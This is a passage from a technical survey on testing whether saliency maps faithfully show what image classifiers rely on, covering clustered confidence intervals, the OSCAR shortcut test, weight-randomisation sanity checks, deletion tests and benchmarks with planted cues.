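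The arithmetic above assumes that the images are independent. Neighbouring frames of a video, several photographs of the same bear or repeated scans of one patient are not, because a network that relies on the snow in one frame will very probably do so in the next. If 60 images come from six scenes and all the images of a scene give the same result, there are only six independent observations. With no misses, the upper limit on the true miss rate is then 39%, rather than the 5% it would be for 60 independent images.

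Near-duplicates also turn up in datasets of separate photographs. *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2019) reports that 3.3% of the test images in CIFAR-10 and 10% of those in CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs, have a near-duplicate among the training images. These duplicates cause a further problem because the network may have memorised the picture, so the saliency map for that picture may not be typical of how the network handles new ones.

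Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error. If $E_{i,c}$ is the score of image $i$ in scene $c$,

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c \sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} (E_{i,c}-\bar E)(E_{j,c}-\bar E)}$$

The added term sums over all pairs of images from the same scene. A pair contributes a positive amount if both images score above the mean or both score below it. If scores within a scene are no more alike than scores from different scenes, the term is close to zero. If all images of a scene always score the same, each scene counts as one observation. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, about three times the 0.44 from the ordinary formula.

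Resampling whole scenes gives the same protection without a formula. A program draws as many scenes as the dataset has, at random and with replacement, keeps all the images of each scene drawn, and computes their mean score. After a few thousand repetitions, the range of the middle 95% of the means is the confidence interval. *Inference Dynamics* (2026), a study of image classifiers that keep using visual cues after the cues are removed, uses this method. It resamples photographs rather than pairs of photograph and cue, because each photograph appears with several cues.

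Nataraj, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts*, calculated intervals both ways for programs that outline growths in 681 colonoscopy images from 273 video sequences. A published program scored 1.22 points higher than the versions they had retrained. When they resampled images, the interval for that difference ran from 0.44 to 2.01, so the published program seemed to be better. When they resampled sequences, the interval for the same difference widened to between −0.25 and 2.61, which includes zero.

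All of this describes one trained network. If the claim is about a training method, the networks are also a sample, because the same method with a different random start can produce a network that relies on different things. To compare training methods, *Inference Dynamics* used three random starts and resampled those before resampling the photographs.

### Average maps

Instead of averaging scores, one can average the maps pixel by pixel:

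$$\bar M_p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_{i,p}$$

Averaging the maps keeps the positions that a score discards, but it makes sense only if a position means the same thing in every image, which isn't the case in ordinary photographs. Suppose every map covers its object exactly and evenly. The average at a pixel then depends on how often an object covers that pixel. Photographers favour the middle of the frame, so the result is a blob at the centre. Maps that land just beside the object average to a slightly wider blob, and so do maps from a method biased towards the centre, which means the average map can't distinguish these cases.

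Petsiuk and colleagues avoided this problem by aligning the objects before averaging. For each category in COCO, they cropped the saliency map around every detection, including some of the surroundings, then resized the crops to a common size and averaged them. For people, the upper body mattered most. For giraffes, the importance covered the whole animal, and the average map showed left-facing and right-facing bodies overlapping. For sinks, much of the importance lay above the box. Petsiuk and colleagues then realised that COCO's annotators had not counted the tap as part of the sink, and that the detector had learned to use the tap.

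They also tried the method on a planted cue. They put a blue dot at the top left corner of the box around every fire hydrant in the training images and trained a detector on those images. The average map for fire hydrants had a conspicuous spot in that corner. This was a favourable test because the dot was always in the same place relative to the box. Averaging would have blurred a randomly placed dot into the rest of the map.

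Some images line up without cropping. In frontal chest X-rays the lungs are always in roughly the same place, and software can fit brain scans to a common template. If a hospital's metal token always sat in one corner of the X-ray, the network used it, and the saliency maps were faithful, that corner would be bright in the average map. A token in only 1% of the X-rays would contribute a hundredth as much and could easily go unnoticed.

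### OSCAR

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, December 2025) turned average maps into a statistical test called OSCAR. The test checks whether a network uses a personal attribute, such as sex, as a shortcut for predicting a label, such as a disease. It compares the network's maps with those of two other networks and uses no marked region.

1. Train two more networks. The balanced network learns the same label from data in which the attribute is, as nearly as possible, unrelated to the label. The attribute network learns to predict the attribute itself.
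2. Compute a map for every test image with each of the three networks. Achara and colleagues mostly used Grad-CAM and explained the predicted label.
3. Divide all the images into the same blocks. These can be the squares of a grid, patches that follow the average edges of the images or, for brain scans, 95 anatomical regions.
4. Average the importance within each block and rank the blocks of each image, with 1 for the most important.
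5. Take each block's median rank over all the test images. This gives every network a rank profile, a list with one number per block.
6. Measure how far the tested network resembles the attribute network in ways that the balanced network does not explain.
7. Shuffle the blocks 10,000 times to see how often chance alone produces so strong a resemblance. Separately, resample the images 10,000 times to get a confidence interval.

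Ranks make the networks comparable, because the size of the raw importance scores no longer matters, only their order. Step 6 is necessary because any two networks trained on faces will probably rank the face above the corners of the picture. For each block $r$, let $u_r$ be the part of the tested network's rank that a straight-line fit to the balanced network's profile leaves over, and $v_r$ the same for the attribute network. The partial correlation is

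$$\rho = \frac{\sum_r u_r v_r}{\sqrt{\sum_r u_r^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_r v_r^2}}$$

The balanced network thus works like a control map. If Grad-CAM favours certain blocks regardless of the network, the preference should appear in all three profiles, and the fit removes much of it. The individual products $u_r v_r$ show which blocks the correlation comes from and can be plotted as a map.

Achara and colleagues built strong shortcuts into three training sets. In CelebA, a set of celebrity face photographs, 4,975 of the 10,000 training images showed blond women and 4,975 showed men who were not blond, with only 25 images of each of the other two combinations. In CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, they paired pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) with female patients in the same proportions. In ADNI, a set of brain scans, nearly all the Alzheimer's patients used for training were men and nearly all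 the healthy people were women. CelebA and CheXpert had 1,000 test images each, and ADNI had 502 test subjects. The partial correlations were high throughout, and the choice of blocks made little difference.

| Images | Label | Attribute | ResNet50 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | blond hair | gender | 0.96–0.97 | 0.85–0.86 |
| CheXpert | pleural effusion | sex | 0.90–0.92 | 0.76–0.80 |
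| ADNI | Alzheimer's disease | sex | 0.89 | not tried |

To check that the method doesn't produce high correlations for every network, Achara and colleagues weakened the shortcut in steps, raising the share of training images that went against it from 0.5% to 40% in the faces and X-rays. The partial correlation fell to around zero on CheXpert and below zero on CelebA, as accuracy rose on the combination of label and attribute where it was lowest. The plain correlation between the tested network and the attribute network, which leaves out the balanced network, responded less to these changes.

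Achara and colleagues also tested whether the blocks they had identified affected the output. Inside the network, they turned down the blocks it shared with the attribute network and turned up those it shared with the balanced network. On CelebA, ResNet50's accuracy on the worst-served group rose from 20.8% to 74.8%, while maps with the same values in scrambled positions left it at 21.1% on average. This intervention is stronger evidence than any correlation between maps, because it changes what the network does. The results were much weaker on the X-rays, where ResNet50 went from 25.9% to 30.3% and InceptionV3 got slightly worse.

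The shuffling test in step 7 probably overstates the significance of the results. Grad-CAM computes only a 7 by 7 grid of cells for ResNet50 on images of this size, and software stretches it over a finer grid of blocks, so neighbouring blocks have nearly the same rank and are not independent. Resampling the images doesn't have this problem, and Achara and colleagues report that the two procedures followed the same trend.

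OSCAR needs aligned images, which rules out most everyday photographs, and someone must already suspect an attribute and have a record of it. It can also miss a shortcut that affects only some of the images, because it uses the median of each block's ranks. If a network uses a shortcut in 100 of 1,000 images, those images can move a block's median rank no further than about the 56th percentile of its ranks in the other 900. Achara and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest combining OSCAR with methods that search a dataset for subsets on which a network fails.

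## Does the map depend on what the network learned?

An edge drawing marks the places where brightness changes sharply, and in a photograph of a polar bear many of those places are on the bear. A program can make such a drawing without using any network. A saliency method that behaves like an edge detector could therefore score higher than a centred blob in the check. It would also get the same score for a network that relies on the bear, one that relies on the snow and an untrained one.

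In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps for Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, with edge drawings of the same photographs. They found that maps from some methods looked strikingly like the drawings, which don't depend on the network at all. They warn that a viewer can easily mistake edges for an explanation, because edges often fall on whatever the viewer expects the network to use.

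They use a very small network to show how this can happen. It slides one filter $w$, a 3 by 3 grid of weights, over a grey image, sets negative responses to zero and adds up the rest. Away from the border, the input gradient at pixel $(i,j)$ is

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\; w_{kl}$$

where $a$ is 1 wherever the filter's response is positive and 0 elsewhere. In a stretch of even sky, the filter responds in the same way everywhere, so the gradient is the same at every pixel. At the outline of an object, some of the nearby responses are positive and others are not, so the gradient changes and the outline shows up in the map. This happens with random weights too. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may hold for deeper networks.

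### Randomising weights and labels

To find out which methods depend on training, Adebayo and colleagues computed maps for a trained network, destroyed what it had learned, and computed the maps again. They did this in three ways.

1. *Cascading randomisation.* They replaced the weights of the output layer with random numbers, then those of the layer below as well, and so on down to the input. For Inception v3, this took 17 stages, after which no learned weights were left.
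2. *Independent randomisation.* They randomised one layer at a time and left all the others as they were, which shows whether a map depends on the upper or the lower layers.
3. *Shuffled labels.* They trained a new network on images whose labels they had randomly permuted, until it got more than 95% of the training images right. Such a network has memorised its training set, and on new images it does no better than guessing.

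Randomising the network's weights tests whether the map depends on the network's parameters. Training on shuffled labels tests whether it depends on the relation between images and labels. If a network trained on randomly assigned diagnoses produces the same map of a CT scan as one trained on the correct diagnoses, the map can't explain how the scan relates to the correct diagnosis.

Adebayo and colleagues used four measures of how much the maps changed. The first two were the rank correlation between the pixels' scores and the same correlation after dropping the scores' signs. The third was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the two maps window by window, and the fourth compares the directions of the edges in the maps. As a baseline for no similarity, they also compared real maps with random noise, and the average was within 0.005 of zero on every measure.

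Maps from the input gradient and Grad-CAM changed when the weights were randomised. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that blocks negative signals, barely changed in any of the networks, whichever layers were randomised. The same was true of Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map to get finer detail. For an X-ray of a child's hand, the guided backpropagation map from a network trained to estimate the child's age was virtually indistinguishable from the map from a copy with completely random weights. When a network was trained on shuffled labels, its guided backpropagation maps changed visibly but still assigned positive importance to most of a handwritten digit.

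For integrated gradients, and for a simpler method that multiplies the gradient by the pixel values, the result depended on whether the signs of the scores were kept. In the maps for a photograph of a junco, the bird's shape was still visible after several stages of randomisation, and the rank correlation with the original map stayed high when signs were ignored. When signs were kept, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Training strongly affected which pixels counted for or against the class, but had much less effect on where the large scores were.

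The cause is the multiplication by the image. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, found that it carries the image's own patterns into the map, so the results are similar whatever the weights. The extreme case is white digits on a black background, where a black baseline gives every background pixel a score of zero in any network, so all the importance is on the digit. Keeping the signs doesn't help the check. Even if random weights make half of the scores negative and the energy share discards them, the remaining positive scores are all on the digit, so the energy share is 1 for both the trained network and the random one.

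### The dispute over the tests

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the choice of images confounded these results. Even an untrained network responds more to a digit than to an empty background. If the digit is the only object in the image, a correct map for the trained network also highlights the digit, so the two networks' maps will be similar even if the method is perfectly sensitive to the weights. ImageNet photographs may have the same effect because they often show one object in the middle.

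They state the objection in causal terms. The task determines both the images and what the trained network learns, so one has to vary the task to isolate the effect of training. If $A(x; f)$ is the map for image $x$ and network $f$, $f_t$ is a network trained on task $t$ and $f_0$ is an untrained one, the effect of training on the map is

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t P(t \mid x)\,\big(A(x; f_t) - A(x; f_0)\big)$$

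Adebayo and colleagues had measured this difference only for natural tasks. Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which an untrained network should respond to the wrong parts of the image. In one, they joined a small ImageNet picture from one group of classes, such as an espresso, to one from a second group, such as a baboon, in random order. The label always came from the first group, so a network had to ignore the baboon. For a network trained to about 77% accuracy on such pairs, guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso, but for an untrained network it highlighted both pictures. They got similar results when they added rectangles or circles to handwritten digits and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape.

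These examples show that guided backpropagation can respond to training, but they don't make its localisation scores on ordinary photographs more informative. The check mostly uses photographs of single objects, and on these an untrained network may produce the same map as a trained one. If it does, a high score is no evidence of what the network learned, whether the cause is the method or the photographs. However, *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) points out that failing the weight test doesn't show that a method is insensitive to weights in general.

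Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, object to using the tests to rank methods. Their first reason is that the similarity measures reward noise. Within each window, SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a small constant. Two unrelated noise patterns have a covariance of about zero, so their similarity is close to zero too. A method that returned fresh random noise each time would therefore get an almost perfect result. Input gradients of deep networks resemble noise, which may be part of why they do so well.

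The other reason is that randomising from the top leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. If the untouched lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no random layers above them can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should leave out the lake both before and after randomisation. Large activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose a layer has equally many large and small activations, and the large ones are at least ten times the size of the small ones. By a theorem Binder and colleagues prove, the small ones then have at most about a 3% chance of contributing more in total to a positive sum under random weights. Some networks also have skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of one such network, ResNet-34, its class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones, so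 a faithful map shouldn't change much either.

This explains why a good method's map might change only a little in the early stages of the cascade, but not why a map stays the same when every layer is random, as in the hand X-ray. Binder and colleagues accept that randomising the parameters should affect the explanation. They recommend a yes-or-no test of whether it does, without ranking the methods that pass.

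In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the test. They averaged the maps of 50 slightly altered copies of each image before comparing them, to reduce the test's bias towards noisy maps, and they randomised the network from the bottom up. The gradient methods then did worse, while guided backpropagation was barely affected. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 for VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 for ResNet-18. Noise therefore seems to explain some of the differences between methods, but most of the gap remained.

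Their other version doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It measures how much more disorderly the map becomes when the whole network is random:

$$q = \frac{H(M') - H(M)}{H(M)}, \qquad H(M) = -\sum_b p_b \log p_b$$

Here $M$ is the original map, $M'$ is the map for the random network, and $p_b$ is the share of pixels whose score falls in bin $b$ of a histogram. Across four combinations of network and dataset, none of the ten methods was consistently the best. This measure has a serious drawback for the check, because a histogram doesn't record position. If randomisation moved all the importance from the bear to the sky without changing the scores themselves, $q$ would be zero.

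### What passing shows

Passing these tests rules out one explanation of a high localisation score, that the method would have drawn the same map for any network of the same design. It doesn't show that the map is faithful. For example, a method that marked the main object whenever a network was accurate, and assigned importance at random when it wasn't, would pass every test above. It would also mark the bear for an accurate network that used only the snow.

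A small change to a method can also turn a failure into a pass. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modified two existing methods to use the gradients of all the class scores instead of one, and both then passed. The paper claims only that the change "possibly" improves the maps.

The result also depends on the network, so a method that passed in someone else's experiment may fail in yours. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, guided backpropagation produced noise for a randomised EfficientDet-D0, as it should. That detector has no ReLUs, the units that set negative values to zero, so guided backpropagation works like the plain gradient. For another detector, Faster R-CNN, the randomised maps had a checkerboard pattern, which kept their structural similarity (SSIM) to the original maps high. The researchers concluded that the outcome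 depended more on the detector than on the saliency method, although they used only 15 images.

### Repeating the check on a randomised network

The most useful randomisation test for this purpose is repeating the check on a randomised copy of the network and comparing the localisation scores.

1. Copy the network and give every layer new random weights, drawn in the way that one would draw them before training.
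2. Compute maps for the same images with the same method. For each image, explain the same class as before, because the random network's own predictions mean nothing.
3. Score these maps in exactly the same way as the originals.
4. Subtract the random network's score from the trained network's score for each image and average the differences, with an interval that resamples whole scenes if the images are related.
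5. Repeat this with several random copies, since one set of random weights may happen to favour the objects.

Suppose a uniform map has an energy share of 0.30 and a centred blob has 0.55. Method A scores 0.72 on the trained network and 0.68 on the random copies, so only 0.04 of its score depends on training. Method B scores 0.62 on the trained network and 0.31 on the random copies, a difference of 0.31. Method B's score on the trained network is lower than Method A's, but it is better evidence about the network because more of it depends on training and it still beats the blob.

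Comparing localisation scores avoids the problem with noise. A method that returns pure noise has about the same energy share as a uniform map for both networks, so the difference is about zero. The comparison still needs the other baselines, because if the random network's maps are noise, as gradient maps often are, almost any map with some structure will score higher, including a centred blob.

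If the two scores are about the same, the images may be too easy. Yona and Greenfeld's pairs are a reason to repeat the comparison on photographs that contain several objects, such as the difficult subset Zhang and colleagues used for the pointing game. If a gap appears only on these harder photographs, the method can respond to training, but the scores on the easy photographs still can't be used as evidence.

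Two things can distort the comparison with a random network. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, so a random network may produce some completely empty maps, whose energy share is undefined. Reporting the number of empty maps is better than silently dropping them. A network with random weights is also very unlike any working network. One trained on shuffled labels is a closer comparison because it has learned to fit its training images, but it requires a full training run.

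A difference between the scores shows that training moved the maps towards the marked regions. Finding out whether the network's output depends on the pixels in those regions requires a separate test that changes the image.

### Deletion tests

A deletion test removes the parts of an image that the map scores highest and measures how far the output falls. It changes the image instead of the weights, so it tests the network that people will actually use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* describes the usual procedure, in which a program removes regions one at a time, from most to least important, and records the probability of the class that the network originally predicted. If the map marks what the network relied on, the probability should fall steeply at the start. An insertion test starts with a blank or blurred image and restores the most important regions first, and the probability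 should then rise steeply.

One can sum up the curve by the average drop. If $x^{(k)}$ is the image without its $k$ highest-scoring patches,

$$D = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(S_c(x) - S_c(x^{(k)})\big)$$

For example, an image of four patches might have a class score of 10. Removing the patches in the map's order lowers the score to 6, 4, 3 and 2. The drops from 10 are 4, 6, 7 and 8, so their mean, $D$, is 6.25. Removing the patches in a random order lowers the score to 9, 7, 5 and 2, so $D$ is 4.25. Both orders end at 2 because every patch is gone. Deleting almost anything from a photograph lowers the score somewhat, so the result that matters is the map's advantage over the random order, which is 2.0 here.

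Deletion tests and weight randomisation can rank saliency methods differently. Binder and colleagues compared methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs by blurring the 30 highest-scoring regions of each. Guided backpropagation did substantially better than the input gradient and integrated gradients, although it does worse than both under weight randomisation. So a method can mark pixels that matter to the trained network and still produce much the same map for an untrained one. An edge drawing might also have done well, since blurring changes a patch full of edges far more than a smooth patch, but they didn't test one.

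The main objection to deletion tests is that the altered images are unlike any the network learned from. In their review of gradient methods, Wang and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell whether the score drops because the evidence is gone or because the removal itself has disturbed the network. Covering a bear's head with a grey square hides the head, but it also adds a shape with four sharp edges to the photograph. If the network classifies the square as part of a crate, the score for "polar bear" may fall because of the square.

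Several methods partly address the disturbance that deletion causes. A blurred patch disturbs the image less than a grey one because it keeps the local colours and has no hard edges. A control map helps because its deletions also disturb the image, but the disturbance is equal only if the deleted areas have similar shapes. A random map removes scattered patches, whereas a saliency map often removes one compact area, so a centred blob may be a fairer comparison. Replacing a region with realistic content, as in the background experiments described later, keeps the image closer to an ordinary photograph.

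Another remedy is to retrain. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) describes the remove-and-retrain test, which it credits to Hooker and colleagues. Researchers delete the highest-scoring pixels from all the training images and train new classifiers on what remains, so the altered images are no longer unfamiliar to them. If the map marked the important pixels, the new classifiers should be much less accurate.

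This retraining test measures how much information about the label the remaining pixels contain, whereas the check is meant to show which region the original network used, and that network needn't have used all the available information. Suppose it used only the bear, and faithful maps lead the researchers to delete every bear from the training images. A new network can learn to use the snow instead, or even the bear-shaped holes, and its accuracy may hardly fall. The maps would seem poor although they were right about the original network.

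### Seventeen maps of an AI-image detector

In a July 2026 study, *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues combined a deletion test with the kind of controls described here. They built a classifier that distinguishes real photographs in online shop reviews from AI-generated images. They wanted to know whether a saliency map could serve as evidence when the classifier rejects a photograph.

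They had already found that the detector relied on a shortcut. The real photographs were WebP files and the generated ones were JPEG files, and their strongest model scored 0.9999 out of 1 on a standard measure of detection (the area under the precision–recall curve). When they converted the generated images to WebP, the score fell to 0.7254. Retraining the model with all the generated images converted only replaced one compression shortcut with another. The retrained model gave generated files in their original format a median probability of 0.0004 of being generated. They then solved most of the problem by putting both kinds of image through the same final compression step. Traces of compression can extend over the whole picture, so there was no particular region for a map to highlight.

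The deletion test compared 18 maps. Fifteen came from saliency methods, and three were controls made without using the detector: random noise, a centred blob and an edge drawing. The test removed regions by blurring them and recorded the average drop in the detector's score. A map counted as better than random only if the 95% interval for its advantage, calculated from paired differences on each image, was entirely above zero.

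On the detector from the first fix, no map did better than the random one. That detector classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, so its score was already near the bottom and deleting a region could hardly lower it. On the final detector, 12 of the 15 saliency methods beat the random map on 200 real photographs in which an AI tool had changed one region, and 8 of the 15 beat it on 60 fully generated images. The centred blob and the edge drawing did not beat it on either set.

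The table shows some of the results. In the deletion columns, bold marks an interval that excludes zero. The last column gives pointing game results on the edited photographs, where the marked region is the area the tool was meant to change. Attention rollout combines a transformer's attention weights across its layers.

| Map | Deletion advantage, edited | Deletion advantage, generated | Pointing game |
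|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | – | – | 7.5% |
| Centred blob | +0.037 | **−0.058** | 56.0% |
| Edge drawing | +0.015 | −0.037 | 65.0% |
| Occlusion | **+0.176** | **+0.113** | 60.5% |
| Attention rollout | **+0.159** | **+0.078** | 42.0% |
| Integrated gradients | **+0.119** | **+0.069** | 17.0% |
| Layer-CAM | +0.025 | +0.015 | 8.0% |
| Grad-CAM++ | −0.002 | −0.016 | 20.5% |

The edge drawing beat occlusion in the pointing game, although deleting what it marked had no clear effect beyond that of random deletion. Integrated gradients marked regions that mattered to the detector, but its maps seldom peaked inside the edited area. On these images, the localisation score was therefore a poor guide to whether a map marked what the detector relied on. This was partly because the regions used for scoring missed some of the changes. In half of the edited photographs, more than 17.5% of the area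 the tool changed was outside the region it was asked to change, so some of the valid evidence was outside too.

None of the three relatives of Grad-CAM had a demonstrable advantage on either set of images, and on the generated images a version adapted to transformers was worse than random. This result is worrying because so many people run the check with Grad-CAM, but it may not hold for their networks. Grad-CAM was designed for convolutional networks, and this detector is a transformer. The detector also looks for faint traces of generation rather than an object, and those traces may be spread over the whole frame.

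Kuturin and colleagues caution that an interval that includes zero doesn't prove that a map is empty, as the change of detector showed. Beating a control that ignores the detector is, in their words, "necessary and not sufficient" for a faithful explanation, since it is one test with one way of removing a region. When they filled the deleted regions with the average colour instead of blurring them on the first-fix detector, the measured advantage of their own region-based methods changed sign. They didn't repeat this on the final detector, so its results hold only for blurring. Experiments with planted cues avoid the choice of filler, because the researchers know beforehand what the network relies on.

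## Testing maps on networks whose evidence is known

Nobody knows the correct saliency map for an ordinary photograph, because nobody knows what the network used to classify it. Researchers can avoid this problem by making images in which only one feature predicts the label and training a network on them. If the network is then accurate on new images, it must use that feature. A map that assigns importance elsewhere is wrong, even if it matches what a human annotator would have marked. The main difficulty is making sure that the network could not have used anything else.

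### Objects pasted onto scenes

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, cut objects of 10 kinds, such as dogs and backpacks, out of COCO photographs. They pasted these objects at random positions onto photographs of 10 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Each of the 100,000 resulting images had an object label and a scene label. They trained one ResNet50 on the object labels and another on the scene labels, then tested both on images with either the object or the scene missing.

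| Test images | Object network | Scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object on scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on plain grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

With ten classes, guessing gives 10%. For the same picture of a dog in a bedroom, a faithful map should therefore be bright on the dog for the object network and much dimmer there for the scene network. If $G(f)$ is the mean importance of the object's pixels, averaged over the images that network $f$ classifies correctly, the model contrast score is

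$$\mathrm{MCS} = G(f_{\text{object}}) - G(f_{\text{scene}})$$

The subtraction stops a useless method from doing well. A method that gave every pixel a score of zero would never mark the dog by mistake, but its contrast would be zero. Of the saliency methods Yang and Kim tested, Grad-CAM had the largest contrast.

They also trained ten scene networks for which the dog was progressively less useful. The first network's training images had a dog in every picture of one scene class, the second's had dogs throughout two classes, and so on up to all ten. When only the bamboo forests had dogs, removing the dog cut accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When every class had dogs, accuracy fell only from 95% to 93%. The importance that Grad-CAM gave to the dog followed this change closely. Guided backpropagation's maps hardly changed, and the dog's outline was visible in all of them.

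In another test, Yang and Kim adjusted the pixels of a pasted dog so that it still looked like a dog, but adding it to a scene barely changed any class score. In over 80% of the images, most methods gave this dog much more importance than the scenery it covered. Grad-CAM and the input gradient were the exceptions. Methods that multiply by the image, such as integrated gradients, are especially prone to this error.

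The input gradient did well on this test but its contrast score was low, so the choice of test affects the ranking. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2020) extended the dataset to more objects and scenes and compared methods on several kinds of score. No method was best on all of them, though Grad-CAM and RISE did fairly well on most.

### Labels that force a network to use the cue

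A network can ignore a planted cue if the rest of the image predicts the label just as well. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) identified this problem in an earlier benchmark of dogs and birds, in which the background always matched the animal. The benchmark's designers had concluded that a correct map should mark only the background, because their network was accurate on backgrounds alone. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same images and found that it was accurate on either the backgrounds or the animals alone, so a map that marked the animal might have been right.

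They raise a related objection to Yang and Kim's evidence. A network may fail on an object against plain grey because the picture is unfamiliar rather than because it needs the scene. This objection is weaker for the images without objects, which are ordinary photographs of scenes.

Zhou and colleagues train a network on images in which only an added cue predicts the label. They first assign labels at random to images of two bird species, so the birds themselves don't predict the label. They then add a cue, such as a watermark, to every image with one of the two labels. More generally, if each original label is kept with probability $r$ and flipped otherwise, a network that ignores the cue has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$. Random assignment corresponds to $r = 0.5$, which gives a limit of 50%. A network that ignores the cue would then have about a $10^{-44}$ chance of classifying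 at least 190 of 200 test images correctly, so a network that does this well has certainly learned the cue.

The researchers used five cues: blurred surroundings, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colours, a stripe of noisy pixels and a watermark. The marked region contains every place where the cue could appear and is the same for both labels. This matters because a network can also use the absence of a watermark, and the evidence is then in the empty strip where the watermark would have been.

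They trained 100 networks, and 70 of them were more than 95% accurate. For those 70, nearly all of a map's importance should fall inside the region, whatever the region's size. None of the five methods achieved this consistently. The best was SHAP, which divides the output among the pixels using a game-theory rule for sharing a payoff among players. On average, it put 69% of its importance inside regions that filled 40% of the image. A uniform map would put 40% there, so SHAP was about halfway between a uniform map and a perfect score of 100%.

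The result also depended on the cue. Maps were often better at marking a watermark than at marking the place where one was missing. The network must have relied on the cue more as its accuracy rose during training. SHAP accordingly gave the watermark more importance, but the trend was weak or noisy for other combinations of method and cue. SHAP was also less effective on small watermarks than on large ones, although making a cue fainter should not affect the map if the network still uses it. People are least likely to notice small, faint cues without a map.

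### Rules that combine several objects

In the experiments described so far, a correct map marks a single region. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2021), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, point out that a network may need several regions. For example, a network may label a photograph "baseball bat" based on a player together with a glove, and a faithful map would then mark the player and the glove but not the bat.

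The simulated images are black and measure 64 by 64 pixels. Each can contain a letter A or B, a box of 10 by 10 pixels and a box of 4 by 4 pixels, all in random places. There are 12 possible combinations, and a rule assigns a label to each. Under the simplest rule, the label is 1 if the large box is present. Under another, it is 1 only if both boxes are present. Under a conditional rule, the label depends on the large box when the small box is present, and on the letter otherwise.

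Kim and colleagues trained a convolutional network on each of seven rules and tested it on new images of every combination. Some combinations differ in only one object, so the network's accuracy on them shows whether it learned the intended rule. They then compared the maps from ten saliency methods with the correct regions and counted an average intersection over union above 0.5 as success.

When one object decided the label, most methods did reasonably well on average, but they got worse as the images contained more irrelevant objects. When the rule combined objects, no method reached a score of 0.5. The maps for different rules also became hard to tell apart, so a person could not have used them to work out which rule a network followed. Even methods that pass the weight randomisation test failed on some images.

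Their criterion is stricter than it sounds. The small box has 16 pixels, so a map that marks a 6-by-6-pixel square around it has an intersection over union of only 16/36, or 0.44. Blurry maps may therefore account for part of the failure. But Kim and colleagues also found maps that highlighted irrelevant objects more than relevant ones, which blur does not explain.

Combining features causes problems even for a method as direct as occlusion. Suppose a network outputs 1 for "polar bear" and 0 otherwise, and a photograph shows a bear on snow.

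| What the network needs | Output with bear covered | Output with snow covered | Importance of bear | Importance of snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bear only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bear and snow together | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Either bear or snow | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the map is blank although the output would drop to 0 if both regions were covered. A map with one score per pixel cannot show that two regions are interchangeable. Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026), in *H-Sets*, also argue that most methods overlook such interactions. They propose scoring groups of pixels whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects.

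### Questions about rendered shapes

In the experiments above, a map can often do well by marking the most conspicuous object. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, prevented this by asking different questions about the same image. They rendered 10,000 scenes, each with three to ten coloured solids at random positions on a grey floor. A typical question is "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The network has to find the sphere among the other shapes to answer it, and another question about the same scene may concern a cube.

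The test used 39,761 questions about single objects, and the network answered 98.2% of them correctly. The table shows average scores for the correct answers. The last column counts importance on any object in the scene.

| Method | Energy share, target | Top-$k$ share, target | Energy share, all objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Excitation Backprop | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
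| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Input gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

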